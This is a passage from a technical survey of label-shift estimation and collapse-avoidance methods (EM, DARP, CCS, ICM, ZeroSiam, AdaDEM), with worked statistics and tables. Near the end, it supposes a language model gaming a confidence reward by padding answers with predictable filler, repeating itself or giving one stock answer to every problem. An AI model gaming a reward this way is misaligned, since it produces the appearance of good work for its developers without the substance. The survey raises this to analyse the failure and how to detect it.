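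Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, measured how much calibration matters. They used held-out labelled examples to fit one number that adjusts the model's overall confidence and one number per class that corrects any bias towards that class. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old share, so lower is better. Each sample size is the number of held-out labelled examples, and the CIFAR-10 test sets were the same size. The confusion-matrix figures are for the version that uses probabilities.

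| Data | Outputs | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large shift, 8,000 examples | Raw | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| | Calibrated | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |
| Eye disease, healthy share 73% → 90%, 1,500 examples | Raw | 0.0567 | 0.0256 |
| | Calibrated | 0.0104 | 0.0142 |

EM was the worse method on both datasets with raw outputs but the better one with calibrated outputs. Tempering the confidence alone did little for EM on either dataset, so the per-class correction matters. Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the quantity EM maximises has no local maxima below the global one, a possibility that had worried Saerens and colleagues.

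*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes these two approaches as state of the art among methods that work from a finished classifier's outputs, and notes that later work rarely mentions that EM needs a reasonably accurate classifier. Both approaches also need labelled examples, either to measure error rates or to calibrate the classifier.

### Estimating shares during training

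The same problem arises in semi-supervised learning, where there is a small labelled set and the model is still changing. In *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 150 times as many images as its rarest. In the pseudo-labels, the ratio was 1,046 to 1, so the model's predictions were a much worse guide to the proportions than the labelled data.

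The DARP method changes the pseudo-labels as little as possible while making the class totals match a target. It resembles Sinkhorn balancing, except that confident labels move less. For example, a correction that lowers an uncertain label from 0.60 to 0.37 lowers a confident one only from 0.90 to 0.85. DARP cut the error on a balanced test set by up to 77% for one existing method and by up to 31% and 53% for two others. These figures measure the benefit of the whole correction, not the accuracy of the estimated class shares.

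If the labelled and unlabelled data have the same class proportions, DARP uses those of the labelled set as its target. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues hold out 10 labelled examples per class, train a separate classifier on the rest, and invert its confusion matrix to estimate the unlabelled proportions.

*CReST* (2021) builds on the observation that pseudo-labels for rare classes are usually correct, though there are too few of them. Suppose 10% of the data belong to class 1, and a cautious model assigns label 1 to 30% of class 1 and 0.5% of class 0. It labels only 3.45% of the data as class 1, but 87% of those labels are right. CReST adds examples with such labels to the training set, favouring the rare classes, and retrains the model over several rounds. One version also strengthens distribution alignment each round.

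This recipe suits models that learned from skewed data and so rarely predict the rare class. A weak supervisor trained on balanced data predicts the rare class too often. In the running example, only 8 of its 26 labels for class 1 are right, so favouring them would add mostly wrong labels.

More recent methods try to handle unlabelled data whose class proportions differ from those of the labelled set. *SimPro* (2024) assumes nothing about the unlabelled proportions and estimates them by EM during training. In *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025), Pham, Herrmann and Zabih found that SimPro clearly overestimated the common classes in most of the five settings they compared, so they estimate the proportions in a separate first stage and keep them fixed while training the final classifier.

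Their estimator corrects the model's average prediction with the errors it makes on labelled examples. For two classes it is

$$\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[f_i + \frac{a_i}{\pi(y_i)}\,(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1, $a_i$ is 1 for labelled examples and 0 for the others, and $\pi(y)$ is the chance that an example of class $y$ is labelled. If a random tenth of the data is labelled, the formula reduces to the average prediction plus the average error on the labelled examples. For the two-output supervisor, this gives 0.356 − 0.256 = 0.10.

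The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the labelling chances are right, so Pham and colleagues call it doubly robust. In their setting, the labelling chances are unknown. If they were known, the class sizes could be calculated directly. For example, if a dataset contains 50 labelled members of class 1 and each member had a 50% chance of being labelled, the class has about 100 members. Pham and colleagues estimate the chances by EM, again assuming label shift.

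Their estimates were closer to the true distribution than SimPro's in four of the five settings. In the fifth, the estimate was no better, but the classifier trained with it was still more accurate than SimPro, so the gain in accuracy can't come entirely from better proportions.

*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that pseudo-labels in SimPro and a similar method depend heavily on how accurately the class proportions are estimated, and makes its own initial estimate before training starts. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a loss that pulls each batch's predictions towards the overall class proportions, but it still needs those proportions as an input. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) considers a harder case, with very few labels per class and arbitrary unlabelled data,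 and treats the class counts of the unlabelled data as unavailable.

### A student that sets its own target

Estimating the class proportions from the student's own predictions would remove the protection that balancing provides. If the student scores 90% of a batch above 0.5, and the threshold is then set so that 90% of the batch gets label 1, the hardened labels are the same as with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Distribution alignment fails in the same way, because if the target equals the model's own average prediction, the correction factor is 1 for every class. As the student collapses, the estimated proportions shift with it, so the target does not counteract the collapse.

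Running EM on the student's outputs doesn't solve this. For example, suppose a student outputs either 0.8 or 0.2 on the data with 10% in class 1, and EM correctly returns 10%. If a shared shift then multiplies every example's odds of class 1 by four, the outputs become 0.94 and 0.50. The ranking is unchanged, and recalibration would restore the original outputs. But EM relies on the outputs being calibrated, so it now estimates that 100% of the data belong to class 1.

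A confusion matrix measured before the shift has a similar defect. With error rates of 20% on each class, the formula converts an observed share of 26% into an estimate of 10%, 32% into 20%, and 80% into 100%. The estimate therefore enlarges the student's drift by two thirds. Measuring the matrix again after each change in the student would fix this, but it requires keeping a trusted labelled set. After a complete collapse, $t$ and $f$ are equal and the formula has no solution, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

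The same predictions can support opposite corrections. *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on images and text from the web, where some classes are far more common than others. It estimates from incoming images how strongly the model's predictions lean towards each class, and treats that lean as a bias to remove. SimPro instead treats such a lean as evidence that the class is common, and the predictions alone can't show which is right.

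Estimating the proportions from something that the student's training doesn't change avoids this problem. The supervisor's labels work because they are fixed before the student trains, and the proportions from Pham and colleagues' separate first stage also work.

### How many trusted labels it takes

Correcting the class proportions in a weak supervisor's labels requires knowing its error rates. The supervisor can't measure these by checking its own work. Someone has to establish the right answers for a small sample, perhaps by having experts spend hours on each item, and compare the supervisor's labels with them.

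If that sample comes at random from the data that the student will train on, no error rates are needed, because one can simply count the classes. To get the share of class 1 to within five points with 95% confidence, the sample size is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

Estimating a class's share to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 139 randomly sampled labels when the true share is 10%. It takes about 385 when the share is 50%, which is the worst case, so 385 labels are enough when the share is unknown.

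Using the sample to measure the supervisor's error rates takes far more labels. If $n_1$ trusted examples come from class 1 and $n_0$ from class 0, and there are so many unlabelled examples that $q$ is practically exact, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}+\frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{n_1}}$$

The next table applies this to a true share of 10%, with the same tolerance of five points and equal numbers from each class.

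| Supervisor's accuracy on each class | Trusted examples per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 178 | 356 |
| 80% | 561 | 1,122 |
| 70% | 1,654 | 3,308 |

If the supervisor is 80% accurate, estimating class proportions with its confusion matrix takes about eight times as many trusted labels as counting classes directly. The confusion matrix method makes sense only when those labels already exist, for instance because people set some aside when they trained the supervisor, and when nobody can label the new data reliably. The estimate is then valid only if the label shift assumption holds.

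With ten held-out examples per class, the number Kim and colleagues used, this two-class estimate would have a standard deviation of 19 points. Their task had ten classes and a different classifier, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it shows how imprecisely such a small sample measures a supervisor's error rates.

The weak labels can also slightly reduce the number of trusted labels needed in a random sample. The estimator of Pham and colleagues recalibrates the supervisor's outputs and adds the average error on the trusted sample. In the running example, this reduces the number of trusted labels from 139 to about 115. The reduction is small because most of an 80% supervisor's class 1 labels are wrong when the class is rare.

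A tolerance of five percentage points is reasonable for a class with a share of 10% or more, because an error of that size mislabels fewer examples than the sampling error in a balanced batch of 32 does. It is useless for a class with a 1% share. Estimating that share to within half a point takes 1,522 random examples, only about 15 of which would belong to the class.

The trusted labels also have to be nearly perfect. If the experts label 95% of each class correctly, they will report a share of 14% when the true share is 10%, an error that uses up most of the five-point tolerance. When the true share is 1%, they will report 5.9%. A larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

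## Can collapse be avoided without assuming any class proportions?

Estimating class proportions requires trusted labels, which are sometimes unavailable. A developer then needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the proportions. Some tasks provide one because the answers to different questions are logically related. For example, if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A.

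### Comparing two responses

A reward model scores an assistant's responses, and developers use the scores to train the assistant. Burns and colleagues built reward models that read each response separately and give it one number $s$. The predicted probability that people prefer the second response to the first is

$$p = \sigma(s_2 - s_1)$$

If the model collapses and gives every response the same score, the difference between any two scores is zero and every prediction is 0.5. That prediction has the highest possible entropy, so a confidence reward penalises this collapse. A shift that raises all the scores equally cancels in the subtraction, so it can't drive every prediction to one class as it does in an ordinary classifier.

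The class proportions are also known for reward models, because the developer chooses the order of the two responses. Shuffling the order puts the preferred response second in about half of the pairs. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is therefore correct, and a batch median would only add sampling errors. With the batches of 220 that Burns and colleagues used, the median would mislabel about 2.7% of the examples on average, even if the model ranked them perfectly.

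This protection depends on scoring each response separately. A model that reads both responses in one prompt and then names the better one can still answer "the first" every time. The subtraction also doesn't prevent the model from being confident in a wrong ranking. If the score were the number of words, the model would choose the longer response with near certainty and receive a high confidence reward.

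### A statement and its negation

Yes-or-no questions offer a similar constraint. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used it to find out, without labels, whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows.

1. Write each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No".
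2. Feed both versions to the language model and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation $\tilde\phi$ into a probability of being true, $\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi + b)$. The language model itself doesn't change.

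Let $p^+$ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ its probability for the "No" version. The loss for one question has a consistency term and a confidence term:

$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency term alone allows a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, and the confidence term alone allows one that labels both versions false. The table shows how the two terms score these and two other solutions.

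| Probe | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls both versions false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always correct | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two terms together don't prevent single-class collapse. A probe that answers "Yes" to every question is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, the same as a correct probe's.

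Step 3 rules out a constant answer. After the subtraction, $\theta\cdot\tilde\phi$ averages zero over the "Yes" versions and also over the "No" versions. To answer "Yes" every time, the probe needs $\theta\cdot\tilde\phi + b$ to be positive for all the "Yes" versions and negative for all the "No" versions, which would require $b$ to be both positive and negative. Burns, Ye and colleagues originally introduced the subtraction to stop the probe from reading off which word ends the statement.

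However, the subtraction brings back an assumption about proportions. Suppose the activations contain a component that is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a share $p$ of the answers are "Yes". Subtracting the average moves the "Yes" versions to $1-(2p-1)$ when the answer is "Yes" and $-1-(2p-1)$ when it is "No". With $p = 0.5$, these are 1 and −1. With $p = 0.9$, they are 0.2 and −1.8, so the more common group is close to the threshold at zero. If both groups vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34% of the questions whose answer is "Yes" fall on the wrong side, and overall accuracy drops from 98% to 69%. In this simple model the "No" activations mirror the "Yes" ones, so adjusting $b$ can't move the threshold back. CCS in effect places its threshold at the average score, as distribution alignment does when its target is one half.

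Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced the labels in all ten of their datasets, so their results don't test this weakness. Accuracy, averaged over five language models, was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with the threshold set to split the answers 50/50 | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on true labels | 83.7% |

The second row is an example of balancing. The models favoured one answer regardless of the question, and forcing an even split between the answers, which was correct for this data, gained over four points. CCS gained another four without using the model's answers.

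### What happens to CCS on skewed data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how class proportions affect unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to apply what it knows without giving it any labels. The researchers trained probes on solutions to school maths problems, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%, and measured ROC AUC on a separate test set.

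When every training solution was correct, CCS did much worse than on balanced data, as expected from the subtraction. When every solution was wrong, it did about as well as on balanced data or better. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, and the simple model above can't explain it. Some information about truth evidently survives the subtraction. These tests used ROC AUC, so they also wouldn't detect a misplaced threshold.

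In a second task, closer to practical safety work, the models had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% harmless. At 99% and 100%, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a language model of 70 billion parameters, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion. The probe wasn't trained on the skewed data, so the skew couldn't affect it. Transferring from an easy labelled task avoids any assumption about proportions in the hard one, but it works only if the model represents truth similarly in both.

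CCS can also fail for a reason unrelated to class proportions, because many features besides truth have opposite values for a statement and its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge. Canavan and colleagues added a remark to each maths prompt saying that some character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation, which is presumably less prominent to the model, lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points. A probe that follows the character's opinion splits the data evenly and confidently, and information maximisation also rewards irrelevant splits of this kind.

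### Labels that predict one another

Language models can also judge a whole set of labels at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. They put labelled examples into the model's prompt and measure the probability it gives to each label when it can see the others. The score of a label set $D$ is

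$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ is a weight (unrelated to the confidence weight).

Giving every example the same label scores very well on mutual predictability, because after a long list of examples all marked "True", a language model assigns a high probability to "True" for the next one. Suppose there are 50 questions with two different answers each, and the model predicts each label with probability 0.99 when all 100 are "True". The log-probabilities then sum to −1.0. If the model predicts each correct label with probability 0.8, the sum is −22.3, so the constant labelling scores much higher.

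The constant labelling still scores higher after the penalty for contradictions. Wen and colleagues' rule for such questions is that two different answers can't both be true, and the constant labelling breaks it 50 times. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the penalty is 100. With $\alpha = 50$, their usual starting value, the constant labelling scores about −150 and the correct one about −1,116.

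Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they repair contradictions directly. The search begins with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and looks for contradictions with existing labels. For each contradictory pair, it tries every consistent combination of labels and keeps the one with the highest score. It then accepts the new set of labels if the score has improved, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that shrinks over time.

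The repair step protects some tasks from collapse better than others. On comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must receive opposite labels, so exactly half of the labels on these pairs are "True", which is the correct proportion. On the maths and factual questions, the rule forbids calling two different answers true but allows calling every answer false, so only the starting labels and the path of the search keep the method from labelling everything "False".

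Wen and colleagues also ran the search without the logical rules. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, results were only moderately worse, because the search rarely gave every example the same label. On Alpaca, where the model compares the helpfulness and harmlessness of two responses, the search almost always did so. This is probably because helpfulness is harder to infer from examples than truth, so correct labels predict one another less well and the constant labelling has a larger advantage. The Alpaca prompt also shows both responses together, which is the format that allows a constant answer.

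With the rules in place, accuracy was close to that of training on correct labels:

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (one human label per example) |

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the experiments on data files without labels, and one of them replicated the work with separate code on a different model. They also built a task that ICM should fail, in which the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model links the sun to the quality of a poem. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

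### What later tests say about coherence

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the main reason for ICM's success. A later post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), disputes this. They found that enforcing logical consistency and bootstrapping helped most. Bootstrapping means labelling examples with the model, putting those labels into the next prompt and repeating. These two steps alone closed 83–100% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correct labels. Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the explanations. But both groups agree that consistency matters, and it is the only part of ICM that works against giving every example the same label.

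The advantage also shrank with more data. With about 2,000 training examples, as in Wen and colleagues' work, training on unsupervised labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved the model more. According to the post, this is because long training runs probably teach a model new things, whereas unsupervised labels only bring out what it already knows.

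The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain why the constant labelling keeps appearing. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways of maximising coherence, the joint probability a model gives to all its own answers. High coherence is equivalent to a short description of the answers. "Everything is true" is about as short as a description can be, so maximising coherence alone won't rule it out. The paper presents coherence as a supplement to labelled data, and even a few trusted labels from each class would contradict a constant answer.

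Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and tested whether it finds the intended concept. They took political statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning, and asked about correctness. Bootstrapping and nearly all the other methods gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. These labels could be coherent and spread over both classes but still reflect the wrong concept.

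They also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the value judgements. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths, so 50% means equal confidence on both. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with a ROC AUC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised methods reached a 60% share. The confidence term in CCS assumes that either a statement or its negation is true, which does not hold for value judgements.

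### Changing how the model trains

Test-time adaptation can't use such logic, because each image arrives alone and no rule connects its label to another's. Researchers have instead tried to make collapse less likely by changing the training process. They start from Tent, a method that lowers the entropy of a model's predictions and sometimes causes collapse.

*ZeroSiam* computes two predictions from the same internal representation of an image. The first, $p^r$, comes from the classifier as usual. For the second, $p^o$, an extra linear layer called the predictor transforms the representation before it reaches the classifier. The loss is

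$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and training treats $p^r$ as a constant in this term. The predictor initially changes nothing, so the two predictions start out identical.

With two classes and $p^r = 0.8$, the loss is 0.50 when $p^o$ is also 0.8. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.40 at $p^o = 0.91$, then rises to 0.67 at 0.99 and grows without limit as $p^o$ approaches 1. The second term therefore penalizes sudden jumps to full confidence.

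Constant answers still minimise the loss, although the paper argues that this asymmetry rules them out as valid minima. If both predictions give the same class with full confidence, the entropy and the distance between them are both zero, which is the lowest possible loss. Any protection therefore has to come from the way training proceeds. The paper gives a theorem that, under its assumptions, training settles at a point where entropy stays above some positive value. It also reports one run on snowy images, in which the logits grew rapidly under Tent and pointed more and more towards one class, while under ZeroSiam they grew slowly and levelled off. The predictor moved further from its starting point on streams with more uneven classes, which the paper interprets as the predictor absorbing the push towards the dominant class.

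ZeroSiam does not use class proportions. But its anchor $p^r$ is the model's own current prediction, so nothing in the loss corrects a skew that exists before adaptation. In the hospital where the classifier initially called 85% of images normal, ZeroSiam might stop the remaining tumour predictions from disappearing without restoring those already lost.

SAR, a method from Niu and colleagues, skips images whose predictions have high entropy, because these tend to produce large, unreliable gradients. For the rest, it looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters hardly change the loss, so that one bad update does less damage. SAR doesn't assume any class proportions either. *ZeroSiam* argues that filtering can only be partial, and that the model can still minimise entropy on the remaining images by giving them all the same class. EATA, the other filtering method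 that Amar and Lindenbaum tested, did collapse in half of its runs on one skewed stream.

The 2025 extension, SAR², acts on the representations. It keeps a running average representation for each class, including classes absent from the current batch, and adds two penalties based on the warning signs that Niu and colleagues had measured. The first penalizes correlation between the dimensions of the representation. The second penalizes inequity by pushing the classifier's prediction for the average of the class averages towards equal probability for every class.

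The second penalty treats the classes equally without assuming that they are equally common. Suppose 60 pixels have a logit of −0.5 and 40 have a logit of 0.5. The average over pixels is −0.1, so a method that pushes the average logit to zero would shift every logit up by 0.1, away from the correct position. The average of the two class means is already zero, so SAR² would leave the logits unchanged. Wang and colleagues' class-balanced anchors in image segmentation use the same principle. Without true labels, however, the class means must be computed from predicted classes, so they become unreliable if many predictions are wrong.

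Niu and colleagues report that SAR² gained 21.9% in accuracy over SAR on a ResNet50 during continuous adaptation to streams with uneven classes. They also found that their penalty gave better accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities than the usual reward for varied predictions, which also tends to flatten individual predictions. The 21.9% figure is for one network in one setting, chosen as an example of the method's benefit.

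### Splitting the entropy in two

Another remedy builds on the split of the entropy by Ma and colleagues. With logits $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the two terms are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i z_i + \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Lowering the first term raises the logits of the classes that the model already favours, and lowering the second reduces each class's logit in proportion to its predicted probability $p_i$. AdaDEM rescales the first term so that confident examples keep contributing, and replaces $p_i$ in the second term's effect with $\bar p_i$, an estimate of how often the model has been predicting class $i$.

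When there are two classes and the model gives an example a 62% prediction for class 1, ordinary entropy minimisation pushes the logit of class 1 up by 0.118. If the model's predictions for class 1 have averaged 80%, the new restraint changes this push to −0.060 (before any rescaling), so the example moves away from class 1. Only examples with a class 1 prediction above roughly two thirds still move towards it.

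The new restraint still pushes predictions towards equal class shares, because it responds the same way whether the model overpredicts class 1 or class 1 really makes up 80% of the data. Ma and colleagues tested the two changes separately, which shows how much of the gain depends on this push. The table gives accuracy on 15 kinds of corrupted images, with the model adapting either to each kind separately or to all of them in one continuous run.

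| Method | ResNet50, separate | ResNet50, continuous | Transformer, separate | Transformer, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 40.0% | 31.2% | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| Rescaling only | 43.7% | 37.5% | 54.0% | 59.3% |
| New restraint only | 44.4% | 37.5% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Both (AdaDEM) | 44.8% | 37.7% | 61.5% | 63.2% |

On the ResNet50, rescaling alone did nearly as well as the full method, and it doesn't take into account how often the model predicts each class. On the transformer, rescaling added less than a point, and most of the improvement depended on the restraint. AdaDEM also worked over a range of learning rates about ten times as wide as the range for entropy minimisation. This matters because too high a learning rate is a common cause of collapse, and nobody can tune it without labels.

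### A confidence loss without a batch

All of these methods are for tasks with a fixed set of classes. When a model writes free text, there are no such classes to balance, but Burns and colleagues suggested that their product confidence loss might be adapted for free-text tasks. The loss needs no class proportions because its target is the rescaled product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, which doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

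With two classes, multiplying the student's and supervisor's probabilities multiplies their odds. Suppose the student has collapsed and gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, on an example where the supervisor gives it 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The target then has odds of about 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96, so training lowers the student's probability for class 1. The same happens on every example where the supervisor favours class 0. A constant answer can therefore persist only if the supervisor favours the same class on every example, whereas under the mixed loss with a fixed threshold it persists once the confidence weight reaches 0.5.

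The student also can't sustain a correct disagreement with the supervisor. If the student rightly gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor wrongly gives it 0.4, the target is 0.86, and repeated training on that example would eventually move the student to the supervisor's side. The product loss only slows this down, with a push of −0.04 here compared with −0.5 under plain training on the weak label. A confident student therefore moves much more slowly than an unsure one. This may be why the loss beat plain training on the two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement, as expected, because the student's prediction then stops changing only when it equals the weak label.

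In text generation, the same product could be taken over the possible next words at every step. Burns and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. On their chess puzzles, where the model writes out a move, they got the best results by training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before.

### Confidence rewards for written reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have also rewarded language models for confidence in text the models generate. Wen and colleagues cite two such studies, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Both minimise the entropy of the model's outputs without using correct answers. Wen and colleagues note that both concentrate on mathematics and programming and use particular Qwen models, so their success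 may not carry over to tasks such as judging helpfulness.

The objective can cause the same kind of collapse in text generation as in classification. A model that replies "The answer is 0" to every problem, with full confidence in each word, has zero entropy. Thresholds and target shares can't rule this out, because the possible answers don't form a fixed list with known frequencies.

Text also allows partial versions of the same failure. Suppose the reward is the average confidence per word, and a solution has 100 words with an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 400 words of predictable filler with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.11 without improving the solution. A model could increase this reward by repeating itself or restating the question, even if its final answers still varied.

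Reinforcement learning may delay the worst case, because it strengthens only responses that the model produces, and a pretrained model seldom gives a stock reply to a hard problem. But once such replies appear, a pure confidence reward is higher for them than for careful solutions. Predicted class shares can reveal collapse in a classifier, and the equivalent here is how often the same final answer appears across different problems. If the model gave one answer to a large share of a varied set of maths problems, that would be suspicious even though nobody knows the correct distribution.

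Of the remedies above, ZeroSiam applies most directly to language models, because they also end in a classifier, which chooses the next word. The paper reports gains on language-model reasoning as well as on images. For language models, the anchor is the model's ordinary next-word prediction, so the method needs no list of possible answers.

Another option is to train text generation through comparisons between responses. Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM with a version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained an assistant on the reward model's scores. The confidence-like objective applies only to the comparisons, where the rule that A and B can't both be better prevents a constant answer. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores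 on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and programming. These scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, and any biases it shares with the reward model trained on ICM labels would have favoured the assistant trained without human labels.
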